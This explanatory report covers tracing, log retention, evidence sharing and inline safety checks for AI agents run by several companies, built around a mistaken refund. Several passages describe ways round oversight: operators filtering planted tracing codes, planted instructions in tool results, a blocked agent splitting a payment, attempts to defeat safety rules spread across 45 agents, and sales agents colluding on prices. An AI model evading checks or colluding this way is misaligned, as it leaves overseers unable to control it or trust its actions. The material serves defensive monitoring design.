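Sharma and Shah would therefore send a delegation identifier, the parent delegation and the original goal along with the trace identifier. Each delegation has a scope, an expiry date and terms for withdrawing it, and nobody can delegate more authority than they received. In the refund case, the retailer might allow the platform's agent to refund up to £100 to the account used for the purchase. That agent could give the lookup agent only the right to read one order, with no authority to move money. Sharma and Shah propose this architecture but offer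 no measurements of how well it works.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Ordinary tracing reconstructs a request's path through services, whereas someone investigating agents wants the path of a decision, which may also include prompts, retrieved documents, policy decisions and delegations. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) lists the minimum fields for such a record, including the owner, the accountable party, the outcome of any verification, and identifiers for the run, task and parent event. That list is for a single governed runtime, and separate companies would still have to agree on what each field means.

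These identifiers are hard to pass along because agents rewrite what they receive. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a human request that passes through a coordinating agent, a sub-agent, a retrieval agent and a program that writes to a database. Each of them can have a valid identity while the link to the original request is lost, because an agent in the middle may discard or summarise the approved task. A delegation identifier would be safer in a header that the runtime copies mechanically than in the text that the model reads. Every owner must also still have its logs when the investigation begins, since one owner's early deletion can prevent the records from being joined even if every identifier was passed along correctly.

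### Matching by time, account and content

Without a common identifier, someone has to work out which records belong together. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of a loan application handled by four agents that write to four unlinked databases. An investigator needs 4.5 hours to match the entries for one application by hand, compared with half an hour if the records were linked. At that rate, 100 disputed loans would take 400 extra hours, or ten weeks for one person. These figures appear to be illustrative, not measured. Generative AI produced the first version of the paper's catalogue of threats, which a certified professional then reviewed.

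Unlinked records can also hide a pattern. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attacker who spreads 100 attempts to defeat safety rules across 45 agents. Each agent's log contains only two or three attempts, which look like background noise. Only someone who combines the logs can see that the same 20 accounts made all 100 attempts.

The obvious way to match records is by time, which requires the clocks and time formats to agree. The runtime recorded the coat refund at 13:02:11.655 UTC and the processor recorded it at 14:02:12 UK time. These are the same moment, but an investigator who overlooked the time zone would search the wrong hour. Other refunds may also have happened at nearly the same time. Suppose the retailer averages six refunds a minute, made at random moments, and the investigator accepts any payment within two seconds either side. The chance that at least one other refund falls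 within those four seconds is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 33 per cent. At 60 refunds a minute it is 98 per cent.

Accounts are of limited help in narrowing the search. The model provider knows the platform's account, which covers all of the platform's customers, and the processor knows the credential ending 7Q, which every refund from this retailer may share.

Content is better for telling refunds apart. If one refund in 50 is for exactly £84, then even at 60 refunds a minute, the chance that another candidate has the same amount drops to about 8 per cent. The chance is higher when many customers return the same coat after a sale, because their refunds are for the same amount. The records also use different formats. The model provider's has "84.00" and an account ending 4471, while the processor's has 8400 pence and a payee token, `p_6630`, which only the processor can translate into an account.

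The refund number is a better way to match the records. The runtime sent the processor's confirmation to the model, so `rf_55018` appears in both the text of the third model call and the processor's log. The retailer could ask the model provider to search calls from around 13:02 for that number, and so join two records whose owners never exchanged an identifier. This works only if the model provider kept the text.

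### Planting text that a provider can find

Chocron and colleagues turned this kind of search into a procedure for tracing an unknown agent to the account behind it. A victim sees what the agent did but doesn't know which model provider it uses. The operator builds the agent, controls its runtime and holds the account. The model provider sees only the calls and the account behind them. An authority, such as the police or a hosting company's abuse team, can interact with the agent on the victim's behalf but can't see its model calls. The procedure doesn't require access to the agent's internals, only that some of what the agent reads reaches the model.

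The authority places distinctive text, called a canary, in something the agent will read. In a support chat, this could be a reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19. The runtime includes the message in its next model call, so the provider's log records the code alongside the operator's account. The authority then sends each participating provider the code and a narrow time window that allows for delays and clock differences. Each provider searches the sessions that were active at the time, and either acts on a match itself or returns a ranked list of candidates. The authority never sees the text of unrelated sessions, and the amount of searching depends on how many sessions were active, not on the size of the whole log.

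If the agent accepts incoming messages, the authority can plant the text directly. Otherwise, the authority has to guess where the agent will go next and plant the text there. If it guesses wrong, the agent never reads the text and the search finds nothing.

Exact codes can get lost in ordinary processing, such as when speech recognition transcribes a code wrongly, a web agent strips it from a page, or a runtime summarises the message that contained it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals that survive rewording, such as a caller's tone or the subject and layout of a page. Each signal is common on its own, so the authority picks several at random from a prepared list, which had 30 entries in the conversation tests, and works them into the material. The provider runs a classifier over each session and reports a match if it detects enough of the chosen signals.

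The researchers ran tests on twelve-turn conversations written by a language model, pages from Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), and fifteen hacking exercises that they had built and an agent attempted. When operators did not interfere, the researchers recovered every exact code they had put into a conversation and every random identifier they had planted in a server's response during the hacking exercises. On web pages, simple text extraction kept nearly all of the visible codes for which they report results. Extraction by a language model lost more, but each of those codes still survived over 60 per cent of the time.

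The table gives the results of Chocron and colleagues for signals based on meaning, with five signals planted in each case.

| Setting | Signals required for a match | Marked cases found | Unmarked cases wrongly matched | Unmarked cases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

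Even a small false-match rate can produce many wrong matches, because only one session in the window is the right one. If 1,000 other conversations were active, a rate of 1.5 per cent would add about 15 unrelated sessions to the list, and the rate for web pages would add about 106. A provider could use such a list to decide where to look, but it would be reckless to suspend accounts based on it. Requiring all five signals on web pages cut false matches to 2.0 per cent but also cut correct ones to 86.3 per cent. Planting more signals also helped the provider, which found 99.4 per cent of the marked conversations when nine were planted and four required.

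The detection rates may also be somewhat inflated. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more material, and the researchers did not compare samples of equal length. With only 150 unmarked hacking sessions, one false match changes the false-match rate by 0.7 percentage points. None of the tests used a model provider's real logs.

The procedure also assumes that the provider keeps the text of each call for a time, along with its session and account, and answers authorised requests honestly. The authority must be able to place text where the agent will read it and know roughly when the agent did so. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, no outside provider has records to search. Operators who deliberately filter or rewrite what their agents read can defeat exact codes and weaken the other signals, though this often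 makes the agent perform somewhat worse.

Exact codes are the useful part for companies that already cooperate, and these companies may not need to plant any. Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough passage can serve as a code if it is unique within the time window. The customer's chat message about her coat would probably do. However, the search would lead to the platform's account with the model provider, so the platform would then have to find which of its customers was responsible.

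### Trusting records that someone else holds

Joining the records is not much use if their owners dispute them. Once the £84 has gone missing, the platform and the processor each have a reason to blame the other, and each controls its own log.

A hash chain, which Solozobov's format also uses, makes later changes detectable. A hash function computes the fingerprint of each record. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th record, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text, the fingerprint stored with each record is

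$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Editing record 300 would therefore invalidate fingerprint 300 and every later one, but the platform owns the log and could recompute them all. The chain can reveal the platform's own edits only if somebody else holds a copy of a fingerprint. If the platform sends its latest fingerprint to the retailer every hour, the retailer can detect a change to any record older than the last fingerprint it received.

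A digital signature shows who issued a record. The processor signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the processor signed this exact text. The processor can't easily deny the record later unless someone stole its key. It can still sign a second, different version, so a signature also works best when another party has kept the original.

Receipts give another party a copy of the record. The processor could sign a receipt for each refund, with the amount, payee token, time and request identifier, and send it to the retailer. If the platform's log later omitted the refund or gave a different amount, the retailer could produce the receipt. The retailer could also check the number of receipts against the platform's tool calls, which would expose missing records that a hash chain cannot reveal. This works only for actions that involve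 another company, and it fails if that company colludes with the platform.

According to Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, a valid signature supports the claim that a particular issuer made a record and that nobody has altered it since, provided that the key was safe. A hash supports only the claim that nobody has altered the record, and only if the reader got the hash from an independent source. Neither shows that the record was true or complete when its issuer made it. A compromised runtime can sign an invented event, leave out an inconvenient one, or give different histories to different companies. Li and Xia call this evidence laundering, because the valid signature makes false evidence look trustworthy.

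In the refund case, every record could be accurate, signed, chained and confirmed by a receipt even though the money went to a stranger's account. These protections would still let the owners stop arguing about whether someone had edited a log and look for the step where the wrong account number entered.

### The trust-evidence envelope

Li and Xia propose a common container for such records, called a trust-evidence envelope. It collects what different owners assert about one action without letting any owner overwrite another's assertions. It begins with a manifest, a document that identifies the workflow, the organisations involved, the action, and who will rely on the evidence and for what purpose. Corrections to a manifest go in a new version that refers to the old one, which stays unchanged.

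Each owner then adds signed statements, each naming the manifest and version it belongs to. The coat refund could have these statements:

- **Authority:** the retailer states that the agent may refund up to £100 to the account used for the purchase.
- **Policy decision:** the retailer's policy engine states that version 12 of `refunds-uk` allowed the request.
- **Execution:** the runtime states that it sent `call_9f2`, and the processor states that it paid 8400 pence to `p_6630`.
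- **Status:** the processor states that the credential ending 7Q was valid at 13:02.
- **Disclosure:** the processor states that the retailer's copy omits the payee's name, and under what authority it left the name out.
- **Challenge:** the retailer records that the customer never received the money, and asks for a review.

These and the manifest are the seven components of the design. Anyone reading this envelope could see that the retailer limited refunds to one account and that the processor paid a token. They would next ask the processor whether the token matches the account. Someone reading only one owner's log would have had no reason to ask, because the limit and the payee were in different companies' records.

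A reader checking an envelope must establish whether a credential was valid when the refund happened, not just on the day of the inspection. Withdrawing the credential later does not remove the original statement. The reader orders statements from different owners by their request identifiers and stated causes, because a slow connection may have delayed some of them. If two owners contradict each other, for example because the runtime reports blocking a payment that the processor reports making, both statements stay in the envelope, even after someone with authority has resolved the dispute. If an owner withholds a record, the record's fingerprint does not count as a substitute for its content.

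Li and Xia recommend the envelope only for claims that depend on evidence from more than one organisation, that an outsider must be able to judge without trusting the party making them, and that must remain checkable after a failure or dispute. The processor's decision to accept the agent's authority would qualify, but a retailer deciding whether its own policy allowed a refund needs only its own logs. Li and Xia have not built a prototype or run the evaluation they propose. Much of the envelope's value would depend on whether companies could agree on whose statements to accept and who settles disputes.

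Some systems deliberately keep their records apart. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system for agents in China that splits the information linking an agent to a person between two agencies, so that neither holds both halves. Each agency may log its own step when someone requests an identity, but no one, including an oversight body, can currently combine the two logs into a complete trace from agent to person. The paper suggests that an oversight body could receive the legal power to demand and compare both logs, but that body could then connect agents to people, which the design is meant to prevent.

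## What owners share, and the contracts, laws and privacy limits that decide it

Suppose the customer complains that her £84 never arrived. To get records held by other companies, the retailer depends on a contract, a law or goodwill. It has contracts with the platform and the payment processor, but not with the model provider, because the platform calls the model under its own account. Anything the model provider offers its customers therefore goes to the platform, and the retailer gets it only if the platform passes it on.

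### Five channels between owners

In a log export, one owner's system sends copies of its records to another owner's store as it creates them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trial version of this that sends spans in OpenTelemetry's format to a service the customer chooses. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, that service's own retention and access rules then apply to the data. If the refund platform used Claude, it could have its spans sent to the retailer, but it would first have to separate the spans for this retailer's refunds from those for its other customers.

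A compliance interface lets a customer's software query the provider for records of the customer's own account. Anthropic's includes an Activity Feed of events such as sign-ins and changes of settings. In *Query the Activity Feed*, Anthropic promises to make each event available within a minute and keep it for six years. The other records a customer can get depend on which product it buys. For companies whose staff use Claude directly under an Enterprise plan, the interface also supplies Anthropic's records of chats and files and, in a trial version, the prompts, replies and tool calls of some agent sessions. Companies that build their own products on Claude get much less. Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API* says that the interface does not log these companies' exchanges with the model, and that logging starts only when the customer enables it. Through the interface,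 the refund platform could find out that an administrator had changed a setting, but not what the model wrote about the coat.

The other three channels carry less information. An alert is a short message that something looks wrong, usually without the log behind it. An owner sends an incident notice later, after confirming that something did go wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that companies whose agents work together agree to share such notices, because a fault that spreads between them may surface in only one company. It also recommends that they agree in advance how to handle a data leak together.

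In a request for investigation, an outside party asks an owner to search its own records. Searching the model calls for refund number `rf_55018` would require such a request, which the platform would probably have to make on the retailer's behalf. These requests don't require a standing connection between the companies, but they work only while the records still exist.

### What model providers keep, and for how long

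By default, OpenAI logs all use of its models through its programming interface to enforce its own rules. It keeps these abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. The logs can contain prompts, replies and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. OpenAI separately stores any data a feature needs to work.

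Many customers don't want a provider to store their text at all. Both companies offer approved customers zero data retention, which means the provider processes the text without storing it. The table compares their documentation from late 2026.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Text of model calls, ordinary settings | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring; one interface also stores replies for at least 30 days | 30 days under the standard setting |
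| The same text under zero retention | Not stored | Not stored once the reply has gone out |
| Content that a safety system flags, even under zero retention | Images of suspected child abuse, for manual review | Inputs and outputs, for up to two years |
| Sessions of agents that the provider hosts | Until the customer deletes them; no zero retention | The same, unless the customer hosts the sessions itself |
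| Data sent on to an outside tool | Depends on the tool's owner | Depends on the tool's owner |

The first row is somewhat uncertain because Anthropic gives 30 days as the standard setting but says on the same page that it does not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. A platform that relies on those 30 days should check its contract.

Zero retention would badly damage the refund investigation. The platform has left content capture off, so the account number that the model requested appears only in the model provider's text. Without that text, the retailer can ask the processor which account received the money, but nobody can show whether the model requested that account or the runtime changed the number afterwards. Ordinary settings keep the text for a limited time, so it is probably gone if the customer notices the missing refund after five weeks.

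Whether data is kept under a zero-retention arrangement also depends on which features the platform's developers use. Anthropic's batch processing, for example, stores data for 29 days. A customer with zero retention can still use it, but Anthropic treats this as opting out of zero retention for that data. Under its separate, stricter arrangement for health data, Anthropic rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature.

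In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. The reason, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks, such as hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, are visible only across many requests. A customer with zero retention can turn storage on for just one workspace, a separately managed part of its account. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* warns that the change covers only later requests, so a platform can't recover evidence of a bad refund by turning storage on afterward.

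Buying a model through a cloud company can change who holds the text. AWS's *Data retention*, from mid-2026, required customers using certain models on Amazon's Bedrock service to let AWS keep their data and share it with the model's maker. Anthropic's later documentation states that data retained for Bedrock customers stays with the cloud provider. The refund platform would need to find out which arrangement applied on the day of the refund to know whom to ask for the text.

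Both companies have since designed systems that look for patterns across requests without holding readable text. OpenAI says its earlier checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. Its new Private Safety Processing examines related interactions together, using text that stays in the customer's storage or that OpenAI stores under encryption keys the customer controls. Anthropic's equivalent keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced that the system would be phased in from autumn 2026 and that eligible customers could have zero retention on two of the restricted models in the meantime.

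OpenAI's system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or replies, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's system sends its signal to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, so the customer has to provide staff to handle the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. In the refund case, that customer is the platform, and neither system would notify the retailer.

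OpenAI may withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, even after approving it, if it gives written notice. It may then store the text in encrypted form, and human reviewers can't read it unless the law requires a review. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep the text its classifiers flag and let people read it.

### The reasoning text that customers do not get

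Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and providers commonly give customers only a summary of it. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), its stated reasons for hiding the full text included competitive advantage and keeping open its own option to monitor that text.

A customer's monitor may have less to read than the model provider's, because the customer may receive only a summary of the model's reasoning. Suppose a refund model's full reasoning includes two account numbers and a note that the older account may be closed, but the model selects that account anyway. The summary might read "checked the order and selected the refund account". The provider's monitor could flag the doubt about the account, but the customer's monitor would have only a description of an ordinary refund.

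This weakens some of the controls that researchers recommend. In an example in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, several shops' sales agents drift into charging high prices without communicating, and a monitor catches them by reading their reasoning. A shop that receives only summaries may have to rely on the fallback, in which the marketplace looks for matching price rises. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that investigators link incident reports to records of use, such as o1's reasoning logs. If a model's reasoning is hidden, investigators need the provider's help to make that link, but under zero retention the provider doesn't keep the reasoning either.

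The loss is smaller than it may seem, because the full text does not reliably show how the model reached its answer. Reed and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning can be plausible without necessarily being true. An investigator could use a passage about two account numbers to decide where to look, but would still need the order and the payment record to establish which account was right.

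### Why owners hold records back

The refund records contain a customer's name, purchases and bank details, so a fuller log also exposes more about her. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, calls this a paradox of traceability, because the logging that makes an agent accountable can also become surveillance. It gives the example of a medical agent whose audit trail may hold intimate details about patients. The experts don't think engineering alone can resolve this, since someone has to decide how much privacy to give up for a given degree of accountability.

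Commercial secrecy is another reason to limit sharing. A full trace would reveal the platform's standing instructions, which are part of what it sells. Stein and colleagues note that competitors could use even total figures on AI use by industry or region to find gaps in the market.

Some records would also help an attacker. If the retailer's logs showed that nobody reviews refunds under £100, a fraudster who saw them would ask for £99. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends hiding the thresholds that trigger an automatic shutdown of a shared system, because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them. A company may therefore have good reason to share an alert but not the rule that produced it.

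Liability is harder to deal with. If the platform's runtime dropped the line with the correct account, the platform's trace is the best evidence against it. The platform has little reason to volunteer that trace, and no privacy technique would change this. An owner may even profit from a fault. In the price example, the shops gain from the high prices at their customers' expense, so *Risks and Controls* proposes making it compulsory to share monitoring data.

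The model provider would bear much of the cost of storing, exporting and explaining the records, while the retailer would get most of the benefit. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless companies have a reason to do it well.

### Sharing part of a record

The simplest remedy is redaction, which removes or masks sensitive fields before anyone shares the record. An investigator can usually still tell two accounts apart when all but the last four digits of their numbers are masked. If the order shows an account ending 2209 and the payment went to one ending 4471, the accounts are different. Two unrelated accounts would share an ending only about once in 10,000 cases. But among 100,000 customers, about ten would share any given ending, so a matching ending doesn't prove which customer owns the account.

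Owners can also compare account numbers without showing them to each other. A plain fingerprint of the number would not protect it, since an eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values and anyone could compute the fingerprint of each. The retailer and the payment processor could instead use a keyed fingerprint, which requires a secret key *k*:

$$t = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(\text{sort code} \,\|\, \text{account number})$$

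The retailer computes *t* for the account in the order, the processor computes it for the account behind payee token `p_6630`, and they compare the results. Different values would have revealed the mistaken refund without either company sending an account number, but they would not have shown who made the mistake. The values would also differ if a customer had properly changed her account or if one company's records contained a stray space. Each company holds the key, so either could still test guesses at an account number.

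*Risks and Controls* describes a related technique in which the agent never handles real personal data, only placeholders such as a customer identifier. Separate software fills in the real values just before sending, and only in fields that the recipient may see. This would prevent the model from confusing two account numbers. But if the separate software held an out-of-date account number, a monitor reading the model's text would see only a correct placeholder and miss the error.

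The platform can also share a reference to the full text, keeping the text itself in a protected store and giving the retailer an address for it. The retailer can use the address after showing that it has permission. Most people who handle the trace never see the customer's details. But the retailer depends on the platform to open the store, and the address stops working once the platform deletes the text.

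Aggregates give away the least about individual people. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues suggest it as a model for monitoring the use of AI. Combined figures from several companies can also reveal patterns that none of them could see alone. But one wrong refund in 100,000 changes the error rate by 0.001 percentage points. The strongest form of protection, differential privacy, hides such a case deliberately. It adds random noise to published figures so that, for any two sets of records *D* and *D′* that differ in one refund, and any set *S* of possible results,

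$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

where *M* is the method that produces the figures. With a small ε, the figures look almost the same whether or not the refund is included. This protects the customer, but it also means nobody could use the figures to find her £84.

Access for a stated purpose keeps the full record and limits who may read it and why. Anthropic applies this to the text it retains for its most capable models. By default none of its staff can read the text, but a small group of approved reviewers can in cases such as a safety alert, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Under such a system no evidence would be lost, but the retailer's investigator would need more time and would have to trust the holder to search properly. This suits a disputed refund better than the other remedies do. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* sensibly proposes judging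 all the remedies by whether developers, regulators, customers and courts can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

### The EU AI Act and the refund agent

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its logging duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit decisions and access to public benefits. Refunding a coat is not a listed use, so none of the articles discussed here applies to the retailer's agent in its current form.

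Suppose, though, that the retailer starts selling in Ireland and lets the same agent decide whether a customer may pay in instalments. Judging a person's creditworthiness is a listed use. The Act's "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A company that uses the system is a "deployer". Reed and colleagues find these terms unhelpful, since several companies may adapt a system between its first developer and its final user. If the platform sold a general-purpose agent and the retailer used it to judge credit, Article 25 would probably make the retailer the provider as well as the deployer.

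| Article | Duty | Effect on the instalment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life | The retailer must make sure the assembled agent produces logs |
| 19 | The provider keeps the automatic logs "under their control" for at least six months | The retailer keeps its own logs and any copies it receives |
| 25(4) | The provider and its component suppliers agree in writing on information, technical access and help | The retailer needs terms with the platform and probably others |
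| 26(6) | The deployer keeps the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | The same logs, since the retailer is also the deployer |
| 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs in use | The retailer must watch for faults such as wrongful refusals |
| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them | Unlawful discrimination in credit decisions could qualify; losing £84 almost certainly would not |

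A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a separate chapter of the Act but also concern providers of high-risk systems, so in practice they should take effect on the same timetable.

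Article 12 requires logs that help people spot risks and monitor the system, but it sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. It does not clearly require logging the text of every model call. A retailer and an authority could reasonably disagree about whether a record of each credit decision and its main inputs is enough.

The words "under their control" matter most for an agent with several owners. The model provider controls its 30-day log, but it is not the provider of the credit system. Its duties under the Act, as the maker of a general-purpose model, centre on documentation and do not include keeping customers' calls for six months. The retailer therefore can't rely on that log to meet a six-month duty. It would have to keep its own copies, or have the platform keep them under a contract that gives the retailer control.

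Article 25(4) is the best basis for demanding such a contract, because it covers suppliers of tools, services and components. But only the provider of the high-risk system can rely on it. A shop that merely used another company's finished credit agent would be a deployer and could not. The article also exempts suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model, so the developers of an open-source runtime would not owe the retailer a contract. It is also unclear how the article applies when, as here, the retailer's only link to the model provider is through the platform.

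The platform could also avoid a duty to help the customer by including one line in its terms that forbids credit decisions. When a customer turns a general system into a high-risk one, Article 25 requires the original provider to help with information and technical access, unless the provider has clearly ruled out that change.

Several records remain that no article clearly reaches, even for the instalment agent:

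- model text and full reasoning that the model provider discards under zero retention;
- the processor's link between a payee token and a bank account, which is a payment record and arguably not a log of the AI system;
- the cloud host's sign-in and network records;
- the monitoring vendor's alerts, and its records of who saw them;
- the logs of a service that the agent found while running, with which nobody has an agreement.

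Other laws may require the owners to keep some of these records. Payment and accounting rules, for instance, will probably require the processor to keep its records, though not for the purpose of investigating agents.

Data protection law does apply to the ordinary refund agent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the UK's version of it, a company that handles personal data for another needs a written contract and must tell its client about a data breach without undue delay. The client generally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to inform the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the mistaken refund also sent the customer's name and address to a stranger, the platform could have to notify the retailer, which the AI Act would not require. The same law limits how long companies may keep personal data, so a retailer that stores every conversation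 in case of a dispute must justify doing so.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* concludes that Europe has many relevant duties, but that each law assigns them to roles or sectors that don't match the companies behind an agent. In the instalment case, the Act treats the retailer as the provider, although the platform controls more of the evidence.

### Contracts and standards

Contracts have to cover what these laws leave out. To investigate a refund, the retailer would need the platform to capture the relevant text, keep it for an agreed time, and pass on urgent search requests before the model provider's copy expires. The retailer would also need to be told of incidents by a fixed deadline. *Risks and Controls* adds that the parties should define the terms they share, since "authorised" might mean that a policy engine allowed the refund, or only that a credential was valid. The framework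 also recommends agreeing in advance who settles disputes, since each company may insist that its own agent acted correctly. A large bank might get a contract like this, but a small shop will usually have to accept the platform's standard one or find another platform.

A technical standard could make negotiation easier by giving both sides a list of requirements. The standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on one for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out common logging capabilities and a model of the information to record. By 2025 it was a Draft International Standard, the stage when national bodies comment and vote. Following an ISO standard does not by itself satisfy the AI Act. A company is legally presumed to meet Article 12 only if it follows a European standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal for that purpose.

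Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to allocate responsibility for an agent among their own teams and, by contract, between themselves and outside parties such as model developers and tool providers. The organisation that deploys the agent remains accountable for what the agent does, so the retailer would have to answer to its customer for the £84 whatever the other owners disclosed. The framework gives no right to the other owners' logs, so the retailer would need to secure access before it signed with the platform.

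## Where monitors and safety checks sit and what they can stop

Access to the other owners' logs would help the retailer find out where the £84 went, but only an inline check could have stopped the payment. But an inline check has to decide quickly because a customer is waiting, and every wrong refusal delays a legitimate refund. Someone who reviews the refund later can read more and take longer, but can only limit the consequences, for example by cancelling a payment that hasn't settled or suspending the agent before it repeats the mistake.

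Whether later review comes in time depends on how quickly the harm becomes permanent. Suppose a payment becomes final *T* minutes after the request, the monitor takes *d* minutes to raise an alert, and someone takes *r* minutes to act on it. The retailer can recover the money only if

$$d + r < T$$

An alert raised after five minutes comes too late to stop a transfer that settles in seconds, but early enough to stop one that settles overnight. Such an alert is also more useful against harm that takes many steps, because stopping the agent after the third step prevents the fourth.

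### Five places to check one refund

The coat refund request could go through four inline checks before payment, and the retailer could review it afterwards. The table gives a plausible version of each.

| Position | Sees | Delay | Can stop | Who may change its settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's classifier | The text of each call and reply, and the model's internal activity | Runs while the model writes | The reply, before the runtime can act on it | The model provider |
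| Agent platform's check | The customer's messages, the tool requests and, in some designs, the tool results | Runs before the request leaves the runtime | One tool request, or the whole run | The platform, and often the deployer |
| Gateway | Whichever model or tool calls pass through it | Runs before it forwards a call | That call | Whoever runs the gateway |
| Tool provider's permission check | The credential, amount and payee | Runs when the request arrives | The payment | The tool provider, sometimes at the deployer's request |
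| Deployer's own monitor | Orders, complaints and copies of other owners' records | Minutes to days | Future refunds, and this one if it has not settled | The deployer |

Model providers' classifiers mostly screen for misuse of the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for instance, screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and can cut off a reply while the model is still writing it. A request to refund £84 to an account ending 4471 passes because it is unrelated to weapons. The classifiers do not check for mismatched accounts, even if the correct account, ending 2209, is in the same text.

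The platform's check comes next. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a feature called auto mode uses a classifier instead of a person to approve actions, as *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Reading files and editing them inside the current project need no approval, but most other actions, such as running commands or calling outside tools, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, and the results that tools return, since a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and adds a warning to the agent's input if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

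If the refund platform copied this design, its check would read the customer's request for £84 and the agent's request to pay £84 to account 4471. It would not read the order, which is a tool result, so it could not detect that the account was wrong. Anthropic accepts this limitation. For example, if the user never named a particular job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. A check that read the order might catch the mistake, but a fraudster could try to influence it by writing instructions in the delivery notes.

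A gateway could compare the two account numbers without interpreting any instructions. The order lookup went through it moments earlier, so if it stored the result, it could apply a fixed rule that the numbers must match. This works only if the order database and the payment service are both behind the gateway, and if the gateway's owner thought to write the rule. A £100 limit is easier to write but would let the refund through. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the payroll company Gusto uses a gateway in addition to auto mode, sending its agents' tool traffic through a proxy that inspects prompts and restricts what the tools may do.

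The payment processor checks that the credential ending 7Q is valid, that the amount is within its limit and that the payee exists. The mistaken refund passes all three checks. The processor would refuse it only if the retailer had restricted that credential to refunding the account that paid for the coat. This restriction would work whatever had caused the mistake, and no chat message could change it.

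The retailer's own monitor comes last. It compares completed refunds with orders every few minutes and finds that the accounts differ. The retailer is the owner most likely to look for this mismatch, because it wrote the refund policy, but its monitor runs only after the payment has gone. The retailer would do better to make the same comparison a rule at the gateway or a restriction at the processor, where it could still prevent the payment.

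Blocking one action does not necessarily stop the agent. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software refers the decision to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available. A refund agent whose payment was blocked might split it into two smaller ones, so the check also has to catch the second attempt.

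An employee could approve each refund instead, but people tend to stop reading approval requests. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The result favours Anthropic's own product, and testers in a prepared environment had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Even so, the decline suggests that an employee who approves hundreds of refunds a day would become less likely to catch a bad one.

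### A cheap check on everything, a costly one on the rest

A careful check on every action can cost a large fraction of what the agent itself costs to run. Two-stage checking reduces this by running a cheap check on everything and a costly one only on what the cheap check flags. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the costly one costs *c*₂, and the cheap check flags a fraction *f*, the average cost is

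$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic applied this to its weapons classifiers. In an early version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and flagged about 10 per cent of exchanges for the second to check. The average compute per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of the second classifier. The first classifier accounted for 77 per cent of this, so running the second less often would have saved little.

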